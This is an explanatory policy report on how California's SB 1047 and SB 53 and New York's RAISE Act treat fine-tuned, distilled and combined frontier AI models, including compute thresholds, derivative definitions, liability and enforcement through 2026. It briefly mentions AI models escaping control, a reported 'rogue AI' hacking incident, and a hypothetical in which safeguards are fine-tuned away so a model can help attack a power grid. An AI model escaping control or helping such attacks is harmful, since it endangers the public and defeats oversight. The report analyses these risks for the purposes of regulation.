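# Derivative, fine-tuned and combined models under California and New York frontier AI laws

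## What are these three laws, and where do they stand?

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state legislation on frontier AI, the general-purpose models that take the most computing to build. All three aim at rare and very large harms, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or carries out a destructive cyberattack by itself. SB 1047 never became law because California's governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

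Lawmakers in both states chose which models to regulate mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. They set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single step such as one addition or one multiplication. The threshold is fairly simple to apply to a model that one company trains from scratch and sells under its own name. But much of the AI that people use is a copy that another company has retrained for its own customers, a small model that learned from a large one, or a product that joins several models with ordinary software. Whether the laws cover these, and who is responsible for them, depends on definitions that changed from one bill to the next.

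### From a veto to two statutes

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill would have required developers to secure their models against theft and misuse before training began, keep the ability to shut them down, and pay an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it sorted models by size and cost and took too little account of how people would use them.

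Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It lets large developers decide how to manage catastrophic risk, but requires them to publish their approach and follow it. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), drew more on SB 1047 than on SB 53, which was not yet law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 in return for the legislature's agreement to pass a second bill with changes the two sides had negotiated. New Yorkers call such a follow-up bill a chapter amendment, because each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that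 year's laws. The law firm Davis Polk describes passage of the amendments as a condition of Hochul's approval. Her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), ends: "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

The bill amending the RAISE Act was introduced on 6 January 2026, cleared the second chamber on 11 March and was signed by Hochul on 27 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced most of the June 2025 text with wording taken from SB 53, so much of the commentary from 2025 describes rules that no longer exist. The older text was due to take effect ninety days after signature, on 19 March 2026, so it was arguably in force for about a week. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, according to the American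 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### How developers make and change models

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a training run, software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one. The model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the weights slightly in a way that would have improved the prediction. A frontier training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

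A company that wants a model for medical notes, for example, rarely trains one from scratch. It fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and the resulting model keeps nearly all of the original's abilities. A company that modifies or builds on someone else's model in this way is called a downstream developer.

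Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses scores instead of example text. The model attempts a task such as a programming problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it heavily to teach models to reason at length and work as agents.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers until the smaller one has similar skills at a fraction of the running cost. Training the smaller model may take few operations, although training the large one took a great many. New York's June 2025 text covered some distilled models, but the 2026 amendment removed that coverage.

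Access to a model's weights matters as much as the technique used to modify them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it privately, fine-tune it or remove its safeguards. The original developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

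Capabilities can also grow without any change to the weights. A language model on its own only produces text, but ordinary software can read that text, run the web search or code it specifies, and return the result to the model, repeating this until the task is finished. A composite system combines several models, or models and tools, in one product. Building one may require no training, in which case it adds nothing to a count of training operations.

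### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

"Parameters" is another word for weights. "Active" matters because many current models use only part of their weights for each token, and the unused weights add almost no computation. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

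Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a fifth above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Fine-tuning the first model on a billion tokens adds about 6 × 10^21 operations, one part in 20,000 of the original run. Most of the difficulties with modified models arise because a company can change what a model does with an amount of computing that is tiny compared with the threshold.

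The rule underestimates compute for reinforcement learning because the model must first generate the attempts to be graded. Each generated token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, even in attempts the developer discards. Neither SB 53 nor the amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) prescribe a counting method, but both require the count to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

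For a sense of scale, SB 1047's rules for data centers applied to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs operate well below the theoretical maximum, so a few weeks is a fairer guess.

### What each text requires

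SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply to frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, using or intending to use that much computing. A large frontier developer, which has extra duties, is one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 1047 used the term "covered model" for a regulated model and had a separate, lower compute threshold for models made by fine-tuning one.

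| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Cost or revenue test | Training compute worth over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Over $100 million in compute for the model, and over $100 million in total for the developer | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |
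| Main duties | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and shutdown capability before training; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly outside audit; incident reports in 72 hours | All frontier developers: report at each release, incident reports in 15 days. Large ones: publish and follow a risk framework, send summaries of internal-use risk to the state | Published safety protocol, safeguards and test records; no release at unreasonable risk; incident reports in 72 hours | As SB 53, but incident reports in 72 hours; large developers also register and disclose their owners |
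| Harm targeted | Mass casualties from weapons; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or near-autonomous crimes; harms of similar gravity | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons or autonomous crimes | As SB 53 |
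| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, for violations causing harm or an imminent threat to public safety | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The largest difference is that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of the harms listed, while SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no such ban. They instead require a large developer to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and the state can penalize it for misdescribing its practices or failing to follow them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

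Unlike the revenue test, the cost tests could have let developers escape regulation altogether as chips improved. SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute at market prices. As compute got cheaper, a developer could eventually have passed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. Under SB 53, that developer is a frontier developer regardless of what it paid. Wiley Rein lists the compute threshold among the chapter amendment's additions in New York, but 10^26 was already in the June 2025 text. The amendment replaced the cost tests with the revenue test.

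Maximum penalties fell steeply between SB 1047 and SB 53. For a model just over SB 1047's $100 million line, the caps would have started at about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. New York's legislature set the same caps in its 2025 bill, regardless of training cost. Under SB 1047, the caps for a model that cost $1 billion to train would have been ten times as high. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only large frontier developers can incur them. A start-up with modest revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish a report at release and notify the state of critical incidents, but SB 53's civil penalty provision does not apply to it.

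SB 1047 would also have required a state agency to revise the compute thresholds every year by regulation. SB 53 leaves that to the legislature, though California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer.

### Enforcement in late 2026

New York has set up more administrative structure for its law than California has, although New York's law does not yet apply. The amended act creates an office with power to write rules inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Hochul announced the hire in September and said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Such a requirement would revive something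 close to SB 1047's shutdown duty.

The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). They also pay assessments that fund the oversight. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out the required filing, which includes a list of everyone who owns at least 5 percent of a privately held developer or 50 percent of a publicly traded one. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the act. The unit will also handle laws on chatbots and intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

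In California, only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that the law had not covered the most prominent incident of its first year, a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener thought the narrower law was a mistake. Attorney General Rob Bonta has nonetheless pursued OpenAI. In August he opened a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing open-weight models. He followed it with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

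California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 15 November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Such allegations can rest on California's general law against unfair and deceptive business practices as well as on SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the suit is weak evidence of how far SB 53 extends. StateScoop also reports that Newsom ordered officials in September to speed up a system of independent safety audits. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from January 2026.

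Federal action could still weaken both laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the US attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and in June 2026 House members proposed overriding such laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The leading bill now, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those areas make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain. However, on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

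## When did SB 1047 treat a fine-tuned model as new, and when as a derivative?

SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning alone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill's supporters understood every smaller fine-tune to be a derivative, for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Read literally, however, the final wording makes most fine-tunes neither new covered models nor derivatives.

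### The final definitions

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the enrolled version sent to the governor, set out two ways to make a covered model in subdivision (e). A developer could train a model with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tune an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million. In both cases, the developer would estimate the cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of the run, so a later fall in prices would not end a model's coverage. From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change both operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

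Subdivision (f) listed four kinds of covered model derivative:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning"
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million
- a copy that someone had combined with other software

SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or derivative "by exposing it to additional data". This definition is broad enough to cover both a short run on a few hundred examples and a month of further training on trillions of tokens. It probably covers reinforcement learning too, although the drafters did not mention it, because the graded attempts are data the model has not seen before.

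"Post-training modification" was an even broader term, covering any change to a model's capabilities by any means. The bill's examples were fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. Of these, only fine-tuning could turn a copy into a new covered model. A company that connected a covered model to a web browser and a code runner would have had a derivative, regardless of how much it spent or how much more the result could do.

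A company that fine-tuned past both limits became the new model's developer. Subdivision (e) requires the new model to be made by fine-tuning "a covered model", but a downloaded open-weight model is a copy, and even an unmodified copy is a derivative. On a very strict reading, no downstream company could have made a new covered model. The definition of a developer rules that reading out, because it refers to fine-tuning "an existing covered model or covered model derivative".

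### How the line moved during 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September. Wiener introduced the first, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February. It defined a "derivative model" as any derivative of another AI model, including a modified or unmodified copy or a combination with other software. The definition excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model and set no numerical line between a derivative and a new model. The California Legislature's 16 April version kept that wording, which lasted until June.

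This caused problems because the main duties applied only to covered models that were not derivatives. If a company downloaded an open-weight model and trained it further with ten times the original compute, the result was still a derivative. The company escaped those duties, while the original developer had to plan for dangers in a model it had barely shaped. Under a literal reading, a developer could even have started with a small free model, trained it past 10^26 operations and called the result a derivative.

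On 5 June the California Legislature published the first version of SB 1047 to set a numerical threshold for derivatives. A model no longer counted as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, derivative models had been a sticking point in the debate. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change fixed the bill's biggest problem, which was that anyone who released open weights might be liable for unrelated models that others later built on them. He also defended the principle behind the threshold, that a developer that did most of the work should still bear the consequences.

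A fine-tuner could not apply the percentage without knowing the original model's training compute, so the June text also required developers to supply enough information for the calculation. Another drawback was that the allowance grew with the original model's compute. Someone fine-tuning a model trained with 10^27 operations could have used up to 2.5 × 10^26, more than twice the threshold for a covered model trained from scratch, and the result would still have been a derivative.

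The 5 June text also did not explain what a model became once it stopped being a derivative. Under that text, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another fine-tuned it with 6 × 10^25, the result was over the 25 percent line, but it could be a covered model only if the original 2 × 10^26 operations counted towards its total.

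The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists amendments, proposed for a hearing on 18 June, that changed the line to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. A model fine-tuned past that line became a covered model in its own right. LegiScan dates the next version of the bill to 20 June. The committee did not explain why it preferred a fixed count, but a fixed count is easier to use because a fine-tuner needs to know only its own compute. It also shifted responsibility at a smaller share of the original compute for bigger models: 30 percent for a model of 10^26 operations, 15 percent for one of 2 × 10^26, and 3 percent for one of 10^27.

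In the same amendments, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection closed a loophole for copies by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, and derivatives had been exempt from most of the bill, so a developer could have moved its own model to different hardware and claimed the exemption.

Under the committee's new threshold, an original developer would have had to vouch for its model even after someone else had retrained it with nearly a third as much computing as the original run. The committee acknowledged in its analysis that "it is not clear that this is possible." To show that even a little fine-tuning can matter, the committee's staff compared the amount needed with GPT-4's training data. Leaked specifications, which the staff warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4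 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told customers that fine-tuned models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that total.

Changing a model's style is much easier than teaching it a dangerous skill, so the comparison proves less than it seems to. But it does show that fine-tuning compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. The committee's remedy was to let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, revise both operation counts from 2027.

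Through July, SB 1047 distinguished new models from derivatives only by the number of operations used in fine-tuning. That month, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described derivatives as including copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Orrick (2024), another law firm, gave the same figure for new covered models on 19 July. Neither firm mentioned a minimum cost for fine-tuning.

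The $10 million floor came in August, when the bill went through the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. LegiScan dates the next two versions to 19 and 22 August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin presented the floor as protection for people who fine-tune open-weight models. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model would not be a developer and would have no obligations, and no agency could lower the figure. Fortune (2024) reported that in the final days of debate, Wiener stressed that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning.

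The $10 million floor partly undid the June amendments. The agency could adjust the operation threshold but not the floor, and the operation threshold was less likely to matter as computing got cheaper. The committee's figures gave some reason to think that a much smaller fine-tune could make a safe model unsafe. But even if the state had reached that conclusion and cut the threshold from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^24, fine-tuners spending less than $10 million would still have had no obligations.

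Another August change dealt with fine-tuning in stages. A company that downloaded an open-weight model might not know how much fine-tuning the model had already had, so it could not tell whether its own work would push the total over the threshold. The amended bill therefore counted only the fine-tuning each person did. If one company fine-tuned a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and published it, and a second company added another 2 × 10^25, neither became a developer, although the total was 4 × 10^25.

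That gives companies an incentive to split a large run between them. Calvin expected ordinary common-law principles to stop anyone doing so deliberately. The bill's definition of a "person" may have been the better safeguard. It included any "group of persons acting in concert" (Morgan Lewis, 2024), so companies that coordinated their runs could have counted as one person.

### Three fine-tunes and a fall in prices

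Suppose computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, so that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. That price is realistic for 2024. Mowshowitz cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million for 10^26 operations, or $110 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips. At the assumed price, training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations costs $200 million, and the model is a covered model. Three companies then fine-tune copies of it.

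One uses 10^24 operations, which cost $1 million. This is half a percent of the original compute and below both limits. According to the supporters' account, the result is a derivative.

Another company uses 2 × 10^25 operations, which cost $20 million. That is over the dollar floor but under the operation limit, so its model is a derivative too. The third company uses 5 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $50 million. That is over both limits, so the company has made a new covered model and is now its developer. Under the 5 June version, the same model would have remained a derivative, because the rule required more than a quarter of 2 × 10^26 operations and 5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter.

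If the price then falls to 16 cents per 10^18 operations, a company starting the same 5 × 10^25 fine-tune pays $8 million. The computation and the resulting model are identical, but the fine-tune no longer meets the dollar test, so the result is not a new covered model. The original is still covered because its developer assessed the cost when training began. A rival that trained an equivalent model from scratch at the new price would pay $32 million and would not have a covered model.

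| Version of the bill | 10^24 operations, $1 million | 2 × 10^25 operations, $20 million | 5 × 10^25 operations, $50 million | 5 × 10^25 operations, $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to May | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative |
| 5 June | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Derivative | Derivative | New covered model | New covered model |
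| Final text, as supporters explained it | Derivative | Derivative | New covered model | Derivative |
| Final text, read literally | Neither | Derivative | New covered model | Neither |

At a price of about 33 cents per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million. If computing costs more than that, a fine-tuner reaches the dollar floor first, so the operation count decides whether the model is new; if it costs less, the dollar floor decides. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, presumed that prices would fall below this point by January 2027. If he was right, the operation count for fine-tuning would have mattered for only about two years unless the state raised it.

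### The misplaced cost condition

The last row of the table results from the wording of subdivision (f). A fine-tune had to exceed both limits to be a new covered model. A definition of derivatives meant to cover all other fine-tunes should therefore include those that used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *or* cost no more than $10 million. Subdivision (f) instead required the fine-tuning to use no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million.

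The drafters seem to have copied the cost clause from subdivision (e) into the definition of a derivative in subdivision (f). In the June text, the fine-tuned kind of derivative had no cost condition. In the final text it has one, which repeats the wording of subdivision (e) almost exactly. The inflation adjustment is another sign of hasty copying. It applies only to subdivision (e), so the $10 million in subdivision (f) would have stayed the same while the matching figure in (e) rose.

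Taken literally, the condition would have excluded almost every real fine-tune. At $1 per 10^18 operations, only runs of more than 10^25 and up to 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a fine-tuned derivative. The billion-token fine-tune estimated earlier would cost about $6,000 at that price. Below 33 cents per 10^18 operations, no run would have qualified, because any run expensive enough would have used too many operations.

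Deleting the cost condition would have fixed only part of this problem. The $1 million fine-tune would have become a derivative again, but the $8 million one would not, because its 5 × 10^25 operations are above the limit for derivatives. Before August, the $8 million model would have been a new covered model. The dollar floor removed it from that category without placing it in another.

Other parts of the definitions might have covered these models, most plausibly the clause on copies combined with other software. Subdivision (f) itself refers to a fine-tuned model as a "copy", so a cheap fine-tune would arguably have become a derivative once someone built it into a product. But it is unclear how much software the clause required. Every model needs some software to run. If that were enough, almost any copy in use would have qualified, and the other three categories would have been nearly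 redundant. If it were not enough, a file of fine-tuned weights posted on a website would still have been in neither class. The clause on modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning" would have applied only if the company had also changed the model in some other way, for instance by giving it tools.

The bill's separate test for fine-tunes weighs against a more aggressive argument, that a cheap fine-tune of a covered model is itself a covered model because its weights are the product of more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million. That argument would apply to every fine-tune of a covered model, so the legislature would have had no reason to write the separate test.

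Supporters described the bill without mentioning the problem. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as just "a copy of or modified version of a covered model", with no limits on computing or cost. Mowshowitz's guide held the original developer responsible for any fine-tune below either limit, reading the rule with the "or" that the drafters should have written. He went through the bill clause by clause, but between the definitions of a covered model and critical harm he made only a brief remark about combined software. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group drawing on a TechCrunch report, also held the original developer responsible for fine-tunes under $10 million.

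Law firms gave their clients three different accounts of when a fine-tuned model counted as a derivative. Pillsbury listed fine-tuned models as derivatives without any limit. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) reproduced the statutory condition, with its compute ceiling and cost floor. Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, reported that a fine-tuned derivative needed *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations worth more than $10 million. That is the test for a new covered model, so on this account every fine-tuned derivative would also have been a new model. None of these firms appears to have pointed out the mismatch.

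The literal reading has some support. The wording is clear, and the drafters repeated it in the clause that was to apply from 2027. Calvin also wrote that smaller fine-tuning runs "will never produce obligations under the bill". Taken alone, that could mean they create no obligations for anyone. In context, though, he was reassuring people who fine-tune models, not the company whose model they start from.

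The results also make little sense as policy. The original model's developer would have had to consider what someone else's $20 million retraining might do, but a $1 million fine-tune, which usually leaves the model much closer to the original, would not have counted as a derivative. The bill separately required developers to assess the risks of post-training modifications, including fine-tuning, whatever its cost. A court would probably have treated the cost condition as a drafting mistake, or used the clause on combined software to reach much the same result, but no court had to decide because Newsom vetoed the bill.

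## Who would have answered for a derivative under SB 1047?

SB 1047 would have held the original developer responsible for a derivative, even one made by a stranger, if the developer had failed to take reasonable care before releasing its model. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy without exceeding the limits for a new covered model would have had no duties under the bill. The developer's duties to shut models down and report incidents would have covered only copies it controlled, not weights that others had downloaded. Critics argued through the summer of 2024 that the remaining duties would discourage companies from publishing their largest models.

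### What the original developer owed

SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" for the mass casualties and very large damage it aimed to prevent. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would manage the risk of such harm. The enrolled text required the protocol to include a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The developer had to describe in detail how the tests assessed post-training modifications, and explain how they addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous one.

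Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a company planning to publish its weights could hardly have relied on testing only the version that refuses dangerous requests. A careful tester would also have fine-tuned the model to see what it could do without its safeguards.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harm from the model and its derivatives. It also had to make a derivative's actions traceable to that derivative as far as reasonably possible, which is difficult when a stranger runs a private copy. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or "materially enable" critical harm.

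None of these duties depended on who controlled the derivative, but others covered a derivative only if it was "controlled by the developer". The developer had to protect such derivatives against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours. It also had to file a statement of compliance each year for as long as the covered model, or a derivative it controlled, remained in use or available. A company that withdrew its weights from the internet could probably have stopped filing, even if thousands of copies were still in circulation.

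The natural reading of the bill is that the original developer would not have had to report an attack in which a stranger used a fine-tuned copy of its model. A broader reading is possible because the bill's definition of an incident included the failure of controls "limiting the ability to modify" a covered model. If a developer had designed its published weights to resist fine-tuning and someone defeated that design, the failure arguably affected the covered model itself, in which case the developer would have had to report it.

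The bill did not define control. A developer clearly controls a model that a customer fine-tunes on the developer's own servers, but not a copy on a stranger's computer. It is less clear whether the developer controls a copy that a cloud company hosts under a licence that lets the developer order it switched off. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, described the limit on the shutdown requirement both as control and as possession. These give different answers for the licensed copy, because the developer can have it switched off but does not possess it.

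Earlier drafts would have constrained fine-tuners indirectly. In April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described a duty on original developers to place "reasonable requirements" on developers of derivative models, to prevent people from using those models to cause critical harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this duty in June. Developers could still set licence conditions as one of their safeguards, but the bill no longer required them.

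### The ban on shifting liability by contract

Software companies often use licences to pass legal risk to their customers. Section 22606(c) would have voided such terms if they waived liability for violating the bill, or shifted it to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products. This expressly included terms in contracts of adhesion, which are offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. For example, a company could not have published its weights under a licence that made every downloader promise to pay any judgment against the company.

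A licence could still have forbidden users to remove safeguards, because a rule about use does not transfer liability, but such a ban would do very little to stop someone planning a crime. The clause also did not obviously prevent a developer from buying insurance, since an insurer takes on liability in return for a premium, not access to the model.

A developer might instead have set up a subsidiary with few assets to publish the weights. The bill required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

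### A stranger removes the safeguards

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million and publishes the weights in 2026. A stranger spends $2,000 fine-tuning a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The stranger then uses precise instructions from the fine-tuned copy to attack California's power grid, causing $800 million in damage.

The stranger is not a developer and has not violated SB 1047. Prosecutors could charge the stranger under ordinary criminal law, and the victims could sue, but few individuals can pay $800 million. The attorney general's case under the bill would be against the company.

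The company might first have argued that a $2,000 fine-tune was not a derivative, because the misplaced cost condition in the definition, read literally, excluded it. This argument probably would not have helped much. The definition included unmodified copies, so the copy the stranger downloaded was already a derivative, and the attorney general could have argued that this copy materially enabled the attack. The duty to test for post-training modifications also had no cost condition.

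The attorney general would then have had to show that the damage was a critical harm. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure would have qualified if it caused at least $500 million in damage and a model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. Harm would not have counted if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. The August amendments had added the reference to an ordinary person. Calvin explained that the exception would therefore not cover an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers, even though each paper was public.

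The attorney general would have had to show a violation, most likely a failure to take reasonable care over testing or safeguards, because the bill did not make developers automatically liable for harm. Wiener had rejected automatic liability in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, May 2024). A court would have considered the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

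A company that had tested only the safeguarded model would have struggled to defend itself, because people were already removing safeguards by fine-tuning in 2024. It would have had a good defence if it had removed the safeguards itself, measured how much the model helped with attacks, and found little help beyond what existing tools provided.

The ban on unreasonably risky releases might have weakened that defence. Unlike the duties on testing and safeguards, it did not mention reasonable care. On one reading, a company that tested carefully and reached a sensible but wrong conclusion about the risk would still have violated the ban. The alternative is to judge the risk by what a reasonable developer could have known at the time. This reading fits better with the rest of the bill, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* supports it by defining an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable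 person would not find reasonable.

The developer had to have caused or materially enabled the harm by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. According to the supporters' summary, judges would often also ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the model. The developer would probably win on this point if the attacker was a skilled hacker who used the model only to tidy up code, while the attorney general would probably win if the attacker had no relevant skills.

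To get a civil penalty for the damage, the attorney general would also have had to show that the violation caused it. If the violation was a failure to test, causation could depend on what the test would have found. Had it shown that a $2,000 fine-tune produced a capable attacker, a reasonable company would have kept the weights private, so the failure to test caused the damage. If the best tests of the day would have found nothing, the company would have published the weights anyway, and the damage would have happened even with testing. The attorney general would have had a simpler route under the release ban, because the release itself was the violation.

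For a model that cost $200 million to train, the penalty could have reached $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The stranger's $2,000 would not have affected the calculation. The larger threat was damages, which the bill did not cap. The attorney general could also have sought legal fees, a court order and punitive damages, which California law reserves for malice, oppression or fraud. A court order could have stopped the company from publishing the weights, but it could not have recovered copies already made.

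The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $20 million even before the attack, if the violation posed an imminent threat to public safety.

### The open-weight dispute

Most of the critics' letters and articles about open weights came before the August amendments. The critics all objected that a developer cannot control what other people do with its model. In May, a coalition letter published by the trade association SIIA (2024) objected to liability for "downstream uses over which they have no control". Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, told Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had the most at stake because it published the weights of its Llama models, and the largest of them in July 2024 had taken 3.8 × 10^25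 operations to train, so its successor might well have been a covered model.

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng focused on foreseeability. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he objected that the bill's "hazardous capability" designation could make a developer liable for what someone else did with its model. The June amendments removed that term, but the rules on critical harm still made developers responsible for what others did.

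Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar case in Fortune on 6 August (Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill…*). Heise's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* summarises her as arguing that no developer can rule out every conceivable misuse. She also argued that a mandatory "kill switch" would make people reluctant to build on open models. The next day, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open-source models if the original developer were liable for misuse downstream.

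The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. This was wrong, because someone who made a small modification created a derivative but did not become a developer under the bill.

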